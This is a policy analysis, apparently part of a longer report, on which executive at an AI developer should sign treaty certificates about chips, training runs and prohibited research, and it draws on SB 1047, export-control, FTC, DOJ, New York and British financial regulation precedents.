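A compute officer can vouch for facts that an outside board chair could only review, because the officer's staff buy and rent the chips, run the job scheduler and deal with the cloud companies. The argument for making the compute officer sign is that the person closest to the chips will give the most accurate certificate.

One reason to have the compute officer sign is that news gets lost on its way up a company. Suppose each person who hears about an unlisted run has a 90 per cent chance of passing it on. If the news reaches the compute officer in two steps and the chief executive in four, the officer will hear it 81 per cent of the time and the chief executive 66 per cent. These numbers are invented, and people may keep quiet for the same reason at every step, but the officer should still be more likely to hear.

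A false certificate is also easier to prosecute when the signer oversees the chips. An executive who opens a report on chip usage every morning leaves a record of doing so. If the report showed 10,000 chips running a job that the certificate omitted, the officer could hardly deny knowing that the job existed. The officer could still claim, often truthfully, not to have known its purpose.

### Chips, runs and research

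The chip statement suits the compute officer best. The officer's own department holds the purchase orders, rental contracts and repair records behind the register, and can send someone to count the machines. The most likely gap in the register is capacity that another department rented without reporting it. The 6.9 million chip-hours needed for a covered run would cost about $14 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The compute officer might miss a rental of that size, but the finance department would receive the bill. The officer should compare the register with the company's payments to cloud providers before signing.

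The officer has about half of the evidence for the run statement. They have the scheduler's count of a run's size, but not the count that the run's lead can make from the model's parameters and data. They also may not be able to tell when several small jobs belong to one large model.

The completeness statement is harder still. The officer can report how many chip-hours the company can't explain, but has to rely on the teams' own reports of how they used the rest.

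Prohibited research may use so little compute that it barely shows up. A team could test a forbidden training method on 64 chips for a week, which is about 10,750 chip-hours, or 0.005 per cent of what the fictional developer's fleet provides in 90 days. The officer would see a small experiment among thousands of others. Reading the code might reveal the experiment's purpose, but an infrastructure executive may lack access to it or the expertise to recognise a banned method. An officer who had to sign this part of the certificate would largely be relying on the researchers' word.

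### The technology chief in California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, would have required a developer's chief technology officer "or a more senior corporate officer" to sign a document every year about the company's compliance. The bill covered the largest AI models, those that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Their developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

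The March draft already specified the same signer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The final version kept that choice but dropped the penalty for lying.

| Version of the bill | The yearly document | Perjury |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | Certification of compliance | Not mentioned in the clause |
| 5 June 2024 | Certification of compliance | Yes |
| As passed in August 2024 | Statement of compliance, with an account of how the signer checked it | No |

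Under the April draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer could escape most of the bill's duties by determining, before training a model, that the model would have no hazardous capabilities. The company had to certify the basis for this determination under penalty of perjury, which can carry a prison sentence, but the draft did not say who had to sign. The draft required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a separate yearly certification, but did not mention perjury there. In June the Legislature added perjury to the yearly certification, so the officer who signed it would have faced the criminal risk personally.

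The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection to the certification before training. The Chamber called it a catch-22 because a developer had to train a model to learn what it could do, but could not train it without first certifying what it could do. The Chamber overstated the problem, since a developer that did not claim the exemption could still train the model if it took the required precautions. But the committee agreed that asking for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist was confusing, and it removed the exemption. A treaty certification would mostly avoid this problem because it describes runs that have already happened.

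Other critics focused on the risk of prison. The startup investor Y Combinator argued that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, warned that perjury in California carries up to four years in prison and that developers would have to imagine every harmful use of their models.

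State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that perjury requires an intentional lie. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and wrong predictions about a model are not perjury either. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) supported him on the law. A California prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew the information was false, and prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges because intent is so hard to prove. Brookings also mentioned that an ambitious prosecutor might use the law against a company they disliked.

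The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) made a better argument in its answer to Wiener. It accepted that perjury generally requires deliberate conduct, but pointed out that officers would have to describe under oath the harms a model might "reasonably" cause and assess the risk that the precautions would fail. These are judgements, and an officer who left out a remote danger might later have to convince a jury that the omission was honest. The firm expected lawyers to recommend listing every conceivable risk, which would make the document less informative.

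This objection is much weaker for a treaty certification. The number of chips in a building and the size of a training run are facts, although the law would have to allow a margin of error. The objection still has some force for prohibited research, where a signer might have to judge whether a new method would "significantly" raise an AI's abilities. If an international technical body classified such methods in advance, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides, the signer would have less to judge.

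The June draft also had a provision for honest mistakes that would be worth copying. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith would still count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. Under a similar rule, a compute officer who found after signing that a cluster had been left out of the certification would have good reason to report it promptly.

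Wiener removed the perjury clause in August. Calvin, writing on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that developers would instead send "statements of compliance" to the state's attorney general. The existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would apply to these statements. Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference because perjury convictions are rare. But it also observed that the threat of perjury, which the amendment removed, serves mainly to impress on people that they must tell the truth.

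The concession did not win over the bill's main opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* acknowledged the change on perjury but still urged legislators to vote no, because its main objections concerned liability for what other people did with a model. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The veto of SB 1047 offers little guidance on who should sign a certification. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That objection would apply to any treaty that sets its limits in FLOP, whichever officer signs. He did not mention the signer or perjury, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

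The final bill did add a useful requirement that the signing officer describe how he or she had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed and the testing done, and give contact details for any outsiders who had helped validate it. A regulator could call those people, and could fairly easily catch an officer who falsely claimed to have reviewed records. A treaty law could combine this requirement with the criminal penalty California dropped.

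The words "or a more senior corporate officer" would have let a chief executive sign personally or leave it to the chief technology officer, but neither could have passed the duty to a middle manager. The title "chief technology officer" is also ambiguous. In 2026 OpenAI had a chief technology officer for computing capacity alone, and a company in that position could dispute whether the law referred to that officer.

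### Signers defined by their function

Some American rules avoid such arguments by describing the signer's job. Under the federal rules on water pollution permits, a senior officer must sign a company's application, such as its president or a vice president in charge of a principal business function. A plant manager can sign instead if they are "authorized to make management decisions which govern the operation of the regulated facility", can ensure that staff gather complete and accurate information, and have been given authority to sign by the company.

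The rules are looser for the regular reports that follow. A senior officer can authorise someone else to sign them, by name or by position, if that person is responsible for the plant's overall operation or for the company's environmental matters. The company must send the authorisation to the regulator. If the responsibility moves to someone else, the company must send a new authorisation before or with the new signer's first report. This would suit a company that often reorganises its compute department, since the regulator would always know whose signature to expect.

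A compute officer who controls the job scheduler and the data centres would probably pass the plant manager's test for the chip statement, but the test is harder to pass for research. The water rules require the signer to certify that staff prepared the document under his or her "direction or supervision", using a system designed to have qualified people collect the information. Compute officers usually do not supervise researchers, so most could not truthfully certify this about an account of the researchers' experiments.

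The federal rules on air pollution permits are stricter about delegation. A senior officer's representative may sign if they run a facility with more than 250 employees, or with sales or spending above $25 million in 1980 dollars. For a smaller facility, the permitting authority must approve the delegation in advance. An AI data centre might fall below the employee threshold but easily exceed the spending one, because a few people can run billions of dollars' worth of chips. An AI law would do better to measure a signer's responsibility in chips, or to require government approval for every delegation.

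California's privacy regulations come closer to what a treaty law needs. They require some businesses to have a yearly cybersecurity audit, and a member of the executive management team must certify that the business completed it. That person must be "directly responsible" for compliance with the audit rules, have "sufficient knowledge" of the audit to provide accurate information, and have the authority to submit the certification.

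The first two conditions would apply to AI with little change. The third is too weak, because authority to submit a form does not include authority over a computer. A treaty law should also require the signer to have the power to stop a training run. It should test knowledge separately for each part of the certificate, since a compute officer may know every chip in the register but nothing about the experiments running on them. At Meta, where three executives share the work of obtaining and running computing capacity, each might meet only some of the conditions, and the company would have to ensure that one of them met them all.

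### Pressure from above

A compute officer who refuses to sign may be defying the person who sets their pay. Research on accounting fraud suggests that this is a serious weakness. *Why do CFOs become involved in material accounting manipulations?* (Feng, Ge, Luo and Shevlin, 2011) compared how much executives stood to gain from a higher share price at companies the SEC had accused of seriously manipulating their accounts and at matched companies it had not accused.

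The finance chiefs at the manipulating companies had incentives much like those of finance chiefs elsewhere, even though they faced heavy legal penalties if the SEC caught them. The chief executives, however, had more to gain from the share price and more power within the company than their counterparts at the matched companies. Feng and colleagues concluded that finance chiefs probably joined in because they gave way to pressure from the chief executive, not for immediate personal profit. The SEC's descriptions of the cases supported this explanation.

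The study covers only companies that the SEC caught, and it infers the pressure from pay and power because that pressure could not be observed directly. Still, a finance chief is one of the most senior people in a company and often has professional training in when to refuse. If finance chiefs give way, a compute officer may well do so too, particularly over a run that the whole company is excited about.

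Compute officers do have one advantage in that rival companies want to hire them. Someone who can find an equally good job within weeks has less to fear from being fired, though losing unvested shares might cancel that out. But the company could still replace the officer with someone more willing to sign.

A law that required only the compute officer's signature could also protect a culpable chief executive. A jury acquitted HealthSouth's chief executive even though he had signed certifications. Prosecutors would have had even less to use against him if he had never had to sign.

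### Other people's assurances

Technical officers depend on suppliers, who can be wrong. Carlos Abarca was the chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new IT platform in April 2018. The move left many customers unable to use their accounts properly, and TSB did not return to normal service until December. SABIS, an IT company in the same Spanish banking group as TSB, had built the platform and was operating it with the help of many other suppliers.

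In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined Abarca £81,620, after a 30 per cent reduction because he had agreed to settle. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised its outsourcing adequately. Among other things, he had not made sure that the bank obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready to operate the platform. The regulator could act against him personally because British rules make named senior managers answerable for particular parts of a bank.

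The regulator did not have to prove that Abarca had lied. An offence of knowingly false certification would not cover an officer who sincerely believed a supplier's assurances, however little he or she had checked them. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a critique of SB 1047, suggested that developers might avoid perjury by showing that they had relied on expert advice and so had no intent to lie. That defence is fair to a careful signer, but a careless one could also use it by obtaining the same advice.

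A compute officer at the fictional developer might rent 40,000 of its 100,000 chips from cloud companies and ask each company for a letter confirming that the register is complete. A letter saying that the cloud company "expects" its records to be accurate would be nearly worthless. The officer would do better to ask for figures that can be checked, such as serial numbers, dates and chip-hours billed. Over 90 days, 40,000 chips provide 86.4 million chip-hours. If the cloud companies billed for 95 million, the developer would have used the equivalent of about 4,000 more chips than the register showed, enough for a covered run.

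The law could make this kind of checking a separate duty and fine any officer who fails to take reasonable steps, while keeping prison for those who lie. An officer in Abarca's position would then have a reason to question a supplier's letter even when nothing in it looked false.

### The head of training

The head of training could be the technical signer instead. This person approves most of the large runs, can explain why a team wanted 5,000 chips, and would probably notice if several modest runs had gone into one very large model. They are also far more likely than an infrastructure executive to recognise a prohibited training method from a description of the experiment.

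But the head of training may know little about what happens in other departments. A product team could complete a covered run on a small part of the fleet without the head of training ever hearing of it. The compute officer would at least see that the chips were busy. The head of training may also lack the power to stop a run in another department.

A head of training would also be certifying their own decisions. If a secret run produced an outstanding model, much of the credit would go to the person who approved it. A compute officer has a milder conflict of interest. Companies expect this officer to keep expensive chips in use, which is a reason not to question a team that wants them too closely, but the officer gains less from any particular run.

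Some developers have no single head of training. One executive may lead the first large stage of training while others handle reinforcement learning or adapt models to products. If a law required "the head of training" to sign, the company could choose which of these executives that meant, and it could pick the one who knew least about a run it wanted to hide.

If a law allowed only one technical signer, the compute officer would be the safer choice, because the officer's records cover every department and the officer doesn't choose the runs. The completeness statement would then need narrower wording. The officer could certify having obtained a written explanation, signed by a named researcher, for every job above 10^24 FLOP. There would be at most about 310 such jobs in a period, so the officer could realistically read every explanation. This check would still miss small experiments with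 prohibited methods, and someone who understood the research would have to be accountable for those.

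## A dedicated treaty compliance officer as signer

The compute officer and the head of training both run large departments, and either would have to check a certificate in whatever time was left. A developer could instead have the certificate signed by a treaty compliance officer, whose main job would be the agreement. This officer would question teams about their large runs, check the chip register, assemble the certificate and meet inspectors. The value of the signature would depend on what the company let the officer see and do.

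A compliance officer's job differs from three similar roles that developers already have. The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, advises on the same laws but would also have to organise the company's defence if a government accused it of hiding a training run. Much of what employees tell a company lawyer is also legally confidential, so investigators might never see the inquiries behind the signature. Internal auditors test whether the company's controls work, and if they assembled the certificate, they would later have to audit their own work. A contact person passes on letters from the government, which requires no authority and very little knowledge.

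### Time, expertise and a smaller stake

Checking a certificate properly would be a full-time job. The fictional developer could complete about 310 runs of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. If someone spent two hours on each run, comparing the lead's count of operations with the scheduler's and asking about any difference, the work would take about 620 hours. A full-time employee works about 510 hours in that period. A treaty compliance officer with a small staff could do this, but a chief executive could not.

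The officer could also become an expert on the agreement. When several teams train parts of one model, whether they have to report the training depends on the definition of a covered run, and someone should apply that definition consistently. With help from a staff researcher, the officer could check research plans for signs of prohibited methods.

Inspectors would benefit from having one person to question, especially one who remembers what the company said last time. An inspector who asked for OpenAI's head of computing capacity in February, June and November 2026 could have met three different people. Compliance officers change jobs too, but a company has less reason to replace one when it reorganises its data centres.

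Finally, the officer's career need not depend on building the best model, provided the company arranges the officer's pay accordingly. An officer who held the developer's shares would be tempted mainly to keep quiet about other people's violations. Suppose the officer holds $5 million of shares. If news of a violation would cut their price by 20 per cent, reporting one would cost the officer $1 million. An unreported training run that raised the price by 1 per cent would earn the officer only $50,000, which is too little to justify risking prison. Paying the officer in cash instead of shares would remove most of the temptation to keep quiet.

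### The scapegoat objection

The compliance officer controls no chips, so when the engineer finds the unlisted run on day 80, the compliance officer can send the compute officer an urgent message but cannot cancel the job. The compliance officer may not hear about the run at all, because engineers report problems to their own managers.

A cynical company could exploit this arrangement by appointing someone junior, who would receive a list of runs every 90 days and sign it. If the list omitted a run, the officer would have signed a false certificate, while the executives who ordered the run would have made no statement to the government. The officer would probably avoid prison because they hadn't known about the omission. The company could then dismiss the officer and announce that it had dealt with the problem, and prosecutors might not convict anyone.

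A diligent officer faces a different danger. Staff who worried about a run would send their warnings to the compliance officer, so the officer's inbox would hold the best evidence that anyone at the company knew of a problem. Executives who put nothing in writing would look innocent by comparison. If the officer then gave in to pressure and signed, he or she would be the easiest person in the company to convict. The study of finance chiefs by Feng and colleagues suggests that the risk of giving in is real.

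The law could reduce both dangers by requiring the officer to forward every serious warning to the chief executive and a board committee, in writing, within a day. It could also make it a crime for any employee to lie to the officer about a run or hide one. A head of training who deliberately left a run off the list would then be guilty of an offence, even though someone else had signed the certificate.

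### The empowered official in arms export law

American arms export law already defines a signer with the necessary rights. A company applying for a licence to export military goods must have an "empowered official" sign the application. The definition dates from 1993 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), and the current version, *Empowered official* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022), would need only modest changes to suit an AI developer.

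| What the export rule requires of the official | A possible version for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Works directly for the company or a subsidiary, with authority over policy or management | A senior employee, not an outside consultant |
| Has written legal power to sign for the company | The same, with a copy for the government |
| Understands the export laws and the penalties for breaking them | Understands the agreement and how the company counts FLOP |
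| May inquire into any aspect of a proposed export | May see scheduler records, code, rental bills and research plans |
| May verify that the deal is legal and the information accurate | May recount any run or have an outsider recount it |
| May refuse to sign without reprisal | The same, with someone outside management to enforce it |

Developers would probably object most to the officer's right to inquire, because they want to keep new methods secret. But an officer who could not read the secret research plans could not certify that they contained no prohibited research. A company could limit the risk of leaks by having the officer read the most sensitive plans on its premises, without keeping copies.

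The right to refuse also works differently for exports. If the official will not sign the licence application, the company cannot lawfully ship the goods. A treaty certificate covers past activity, which a refusal to sign on day 90 cannot prevent. Lawmakers could give the officer more influence by also requiring his or her signature on the advance report for each covered run before the run could lawfully begin. This would not stop a team that hid its run from the officer.

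The officer could have the power to pause a run already under way for up to 72 hours while the chief executive and the board decided what to do. Leaving 10,000 chips idle for that long would cost about $1.4 million at the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A large developer could afford an occasional mistake of that size, but colleagues would soon become less cooperative with an officer who made several.

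In practice, the export rule leaves open who protects an official who refuses to sign. An employer can find another reason to dismiss the official, or stop inviting them to meetings.

### Facebook's protected compliance officers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, tried to solve that problem in its 2019 settlement with Facebook, now called Meta. The company agreed to pay $5 billion over claims that it had violated an earlier privacy order. It also accepted a new order, which took effect in April 2020 and required a detailed privacy programme.

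The settlement text published by the FTC (2019) required Facebook to designate one or more compliance officers, including its chief privacy officer for product, to run its privacy programme. A privacy committee of independent directors had to approve these officers, and Facebook could remove one only with a majority vote of the committee. When the FTC announced the settlement, it pointed out that Zuckerberg could not remove them from the role by himself.

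The order also protected the privacy committee. Facebook's board could add or remove a member only on the recommendation of a separate nominating committee. An outside assessor of the privacy programme met the privacy committee every quarter, partly without management present. Zuckerberg's voting majority still gave him some influence over the directors, but he could not quietly replace a compliance officer who refused to sign.

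Every quarter, Zuckerberg and the compliance officers had to sign a certification that the privacy programme met the order's requirements in all material respects. They also had to state that the company had either corrected every material failure it knew of or disclosed it to the FTC. A yearly certification covered the whole order. The FTC said that a false certification would expose the signers to individual civil and criminal penalties.

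The order also told the compliance officers to rely "solely" on their own knowledge, supporting certifications from knowledgeable staff, and important issues raised in the company's quarterly privacy reports and incident reports. This gives a signer who never looked elsewhere an easy defence. An AI law with a similar list should include the scheduler's records and the cloud companies' bills. Otherwise, a team could leave a run out of both its supporting certification and its internal reports, and the officer would have no duty to check further.

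In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had failed to establish and implement the effective privacy programme the order required. *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* cited the outside assessor, who found the main elements in place but said the company still had substantial work to do. The FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme had no material gaps.

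This does not show that anyone signed a false certification, and the FTC does not accuse any signer of doing so in the public version of its document. The assessor's first report covered 25 October 2020 to 22 April 2021. That period ended before the first quarter that had to be certified, which would have been July to September 2021, the first full quarter after the order's first anniversary. The FTC also had the report by the time that quarter began, so the signers could argue that the company had disclosed any failures described in it. They still had to certify that the programme itself met the requirements.

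An AI law should require the officer to certify the same period that outside evaluators examine. If both covered the same 90 days, a government could directly compare the officer's statement with the evaluators' findings, and a contradiction would be much harder to explain away.

Meta called the FTC's findings inaccurate or incomplete, according to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*. It also went to court to stop the agency from reopening the order. A judge rejected that attempt in November 2023, but an appeals court let the challenge proceed (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). Meta argues that the federal court in D.C. has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The government was still opposing Meta's efforts in April 2026 (MLex,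 *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026).

Nearly three years after the allegation, the two sides were still arguing over who could change the order. A treaty could not work at that speed, so an AI law should say in advance who rules on a disputed certificate and whether the run must stop in the meantime.

### Compliance chiefs and the Justice Department

The Justice Department gave compliance chiefs a similar duty to sign, but without the same protection. In March 2022 Kenneth Polite, a former compliance chief who then led the department's Criminal Division, announced a policy for companies that settle criminal cases. Prosecutors would consider requiring two certifications from the chief executive and the chief compliance officer, according to *Assistant Attorney General Kenneth A. Polite Jr. Delivers Remarks*.

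At the end of a settlement's term, the two officers would certify that the company's compliance programme was reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations, and that it worked. If the company had no outside monitor, they might also have to certify that its yearly compliance reports to the department were true and complete. Certifying the reports is closer to what a treaty needs, because it depends less on judgement.

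The commodities trader Glencore was apparently the first company to accept the requirement, in May 2022, according to Mondaq's *Belt and suspenders DOJ adds new certification requirement to corporate plea agreements*. It pleaded guilty in a $1.1 billion settlement, and its chief executive and compliance chief were to sign certifications at the end of a three-year monitorship. BakerHostetler's *DOJ corporate compliance certifications appear to be here to stay* reports that the airline GOL was next, in an agreement under which prosecutors put charges on hold. Reed Smith's *DOJ's certification policy seeks to empower chief compliance officers* (2022) notes that the Glencore certifications cited criminal laws on false statements and obstruction.

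Many compliance professionals saw the certifications as a threat. *DOJ's Compliance Certifications Put Chief Compliance Officers in Criminal Crosshairs* (2022), from the law firm Sidley, warned that compliance chiefs could face individual criminal liability for any misrepresentation. An opinion article in Governance Intelligence complained that executives would have to vouch personally for their companies' reforms and risk prosecution for doing so. In June, Brasseur (2022) reported in Compliance Week that the Justice Department's inconsistent explanations had not eased these concerns. A later Compliance Week survey found mixed views.

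The department answered that the policy would strengthen compliance chiefs, because a company that needs their signature has to show them the evidence. One official, Lauren Kootman, said the policy should give them "adequate visibility and access to information", according to Crowell & Moring's *Empowering Chief Compliance Officers*.

Polite (2022), in *Transcript Kenneth Polite Jr. keynote address at Compliance Week 2022*, gave an example of what he hoped to change. At a meeting with a company under investigation, his team asked the compliance chief a question, and the general counsel answered it. Polite concluded that the compliance chief had no voice in the company. Inspectors could look for the same problem at an AI developer by questioning the treaty compliance officer and noting who answers.

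Polite's argument holds only if refusing to sign hurts the company and does not get the officer fired. Glencore's agreement required the certification, so its compliance chief had some leverage, but only once, after about three years. Polite's speech offered no protection against dismissal for a chief who refused to sign. A treaty compliance officer would have leverage and face pressure every 90 days, so job protection like that of Facebook's officers would matter more.

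It is unclear how much of the policy survives. The department has archived Polite's speech with a warning that its contents may be outdated, but archiving the speech does not withdraw the policy. Prosecutors only ever had to "consider" the certifications, so the practice could fade without an announcement. The department-wide enforcement policy of 2026 directs prosecutors to offer some companies shorter agreements without a monitor and otherwise lets them decide what compliance to require, according to Mondaq's *DOJ releases first ever department wide corporate enforcement policy*.

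Even at its height, the policy could apply only to companies that had settled a criminal case. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counted 74 public corporate resolutions in 2025, down from 104 the year before. Both totals include cases that prosecutors declined to pursue. A treaty law would apply to every developer above the threshold, including those that had done nothing wrong. The law should define the officer's rights itself, because there would be no settlement in which to negotiate them.

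### What AI developers and AI laws have now

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risks, this officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions and received staff reports of possible violations. The officer also had to tell the board promptly about any violation that posed a material risk.

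The first holder was McCandlish, who was chief technology officer at the time. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the company's chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had the authority over training that a typical compliance officer lacks, but also had a research leader's stake in the results. The post did not include a duty to certify training runs or chips to a government. If Anthropic had to appoint a treaty compliance officer, it could choose someone else and keep the Responsible Scaling Officer as the person who receives the new officer's warnings.

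The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, came close to creating a compliance office. It required a large developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but lawmakers later backed away from that requirement. Those personnel would not have had to certify anything personally, but a regulator would at least have known whom to question.

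The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced that text. A large developer must now describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure it follows its safety framework, but it does not have to name the people responsible. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months, which is about as often as a treaty certificate. No particular officer has to sign the summary. The company pays the civil penalty for a materially false statement about its risks, up to $1 million for a first violation.

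From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires each large developer to give the state a primary, a secondary and a tertiary contact. The primary contact is responsible for receiving official inquiries but needs no seniority, access to records or power to refuse anything, so an assistant in the legal department could fill the role. A developer that files false information about its identity, owners or contacts faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day the information goes uncorrected. Over 90 days that is $90,000, which is trivial for a company with annual revenue above $500 million.

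The federal proposals also concentrate on companies. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, would require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. The framework would have to explain how the company's internal governance ensures compliance with it, but would not have to name a responsible officer.

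The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. It does not mention a duty for any officer, but the sponsors were still inviting comments on the text in November. They could add such a duty fairly easily by requiring each developer to name a senior employee and giving that person the export official's rights to inquire and to refuse.

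## One signature or several

None of the candidates has both full knowledge of the training runs and the power to stop them, so a law could require several signatures. Whether that works depends on what each person certifies and where they get their information.

### Four arrangements

The table sets out four arrangements, using the fictional developer's executives as examples.

| Arrangement | Who signs | Who answers for a knowing falsehood |
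|---|---|---|
| Sole signer | The chief executive signs all three statements | The chief executive |
| Backed signer | The chief executive signs all three, relying on supporting certifications from subordinates | The chief executive for the certificate, and subordinates for their own certifications if the law covers them |
| Divided certificate | The compute officer signs the chip statement and the head of training signs the run statement | Each signer, for his or her own part |
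| Joint certificate | The chief executive, the compute officer and the head of training each sign all three statements | Every signer who knew that any part was false |

The divided certificate in the table leaves the completeness statement without a signer, because it belongs to no single department.

Each signer of a joint certificate is liable only for what that signer knows. If the head of training knows that the list omits a run and the other two signers believe it is complete, only the head of training has committed the offence. If all three believe it is complete, the certificate is false but no signer is guilty.

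Supporting certifications are common in financial reporting. Before the chief executive and finance chief of an American listed company certify its accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley, they often ask division heads and senior accountants to sign internal statements about their own figures. The Act does not require these statements, but they help the two officers show that they took care. Collecting them also means directly asking the people most likely to know whether the figures are right. Under Facebook's settlement with the FTC, such statements were one of the few sources its certifying officers were required to consult.

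At an AI developer, the lead of each large training run could sign for its parameters, data and FLOP, and whoever runs the job scheduler could sign for the chip-hours. A subordinate who lied in one of these supporting certifications would be lying only to the company, but could sometimes still be prosecuted under American law. Section 2 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who wilfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if done directly. Prosecutors could therefore charge a head of training who tricked an innocent chief executive into filing a false certificate. They would have to prove that the head of training intended the false information to reach the government, which would be easier if the supporting certification stated, just above the signature, that the government would rely on it.

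### New York's two signatures

New York requires two officers to sign cybersecurity reports from financial businesses. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) makes banks, insurers and other businesses licensed under the state's financial laws report by 15 April each year whether they followed the cybersecurity rules in the previous calendar year. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer, who runs the security programme, must sign. If a company has no chief information security officer, the senior officer responsible for the programme signs with the executive.

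The signers can file either a certification that the company "materially complied" or an acknowledgment that it did not. An acknowledgment must identify every section the company failed to follow, describe the failure, and either give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that the company has already fixed it. The earlier version of the rule provided only for a certification, so an executive who knew of a serious breach had no official form for admitting it.

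A certification must rest on enough data and documents to show that the company complied. These can include reports and certifications from employees and outside suppliers, which the company must keep for five years. The same rule would suit a treaty. A prosecutor examining an AI developer's certification three years later could see which scheduler records, cloud bills and supporting certifications the signers had, and whether anything in them should have made the signers suspicious.

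The rule does not cover disagreements between the signers. Suppose an AI developer's compute officer thinks 5,000 rented chips belong on the register and the chief executive insists they are exempt. Neither would sign the other's document, and the deadline would pass without a valid filing. A treaty law should let each signer file separately and explain the disagreement to the government.

New York also lets a company use a security chief who works for an outside supplier, as long as a senior employee oversees the supplier. This makes sense for a small insurer. But if a cloud company's employee signed for an AI developer, they might lack access to the developer's research plans and authority over its staff.

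The two-signature requirement does not create a separate criminal offence. The regulator enforces it under existing laws, and when setting a penalty must consider whether the violation was inadvertent, reckless or deliberate, and whether the company gave false information. Legislators who wanted signers to face prison would have to write that penalty into the treaty law.

### Britain's map of responsibilities

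British financial regulation tries to avoid shared responsibility. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame for failures around the financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", according to the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks. The PRA later fined Carlos Abarca over TSB's IT failure.

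The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business it covers. Abarca breached this duty. The "certification" in the regime's name is a firm's yearly confirmation that certain employees below the senior managers are fit for their jobs, not a certification of facts to a government.

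Britain's other main financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists duties that a firm must give to a named senior manager, such as countering financial crime. Under the FCA's *SYSC 24 Senior managers and certification regime*, this should generally be the most senior person managing that area, with enough authority and resources to do the job. A firm may split a duty if it can justify doing so and leaves no gaps, but generally between no more than two people. Two managers should not normally hold the same duty jointly, though the FCA accepts exceptions such as a job share or a handover.

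The FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime* also requires banks, insurers and the largest other firms to keep a "management responsibilities map" that is up to date at all times. The map names the managers, shows who reports to whom and gives the firm's reasons for dividing or sharing any of the listed duties. It should also show that there are no gaps in responsibility, and include a checklist confirming that each listed duty has an owner. The firm must make a senior manager responsible for complying with the rules on the map.

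Old versions of the map form part of the firm's records, so a regulator can find out who held a duty on a given date. That would have been useful at OpenAI in 2026, when the people in charge of its data centres kept changing. The rules also require a firm to take reasonable steps to give an incoming manager the information the job requires, including details of unresolved possible breaches. The FCA wants this handover material to include opinions as well as facts. A compute officer who took over on day 75 could learn more from a predecessor's note that one team's test jobs looked too large than from the chip register.

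A treaty law could follow both Britain, which discourages joint responsibility, and New York, which requires two signatures. New York's signers both vouch for a fact about the company, while a British senior manager is responsible for running part of it. The law could make one person responsible for keeping the chip register correct and still require two people to certify that the register is correct.

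### Evaluations of the British regime

The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, and the results were favourable. It surveyed a sample of 140 firms, about 120 of which responded. Among those who answered, 94 per cent of senior managers and 96 per cent of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70 per cent of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

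The PRA itself advised caution about the survey, and firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the survey covered less than 10 per cent of the institutions concerned. The sample size is a smaller problem than the firms' incentive to answer favourably, because 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 and a larger sample would not have made the answers more candid.

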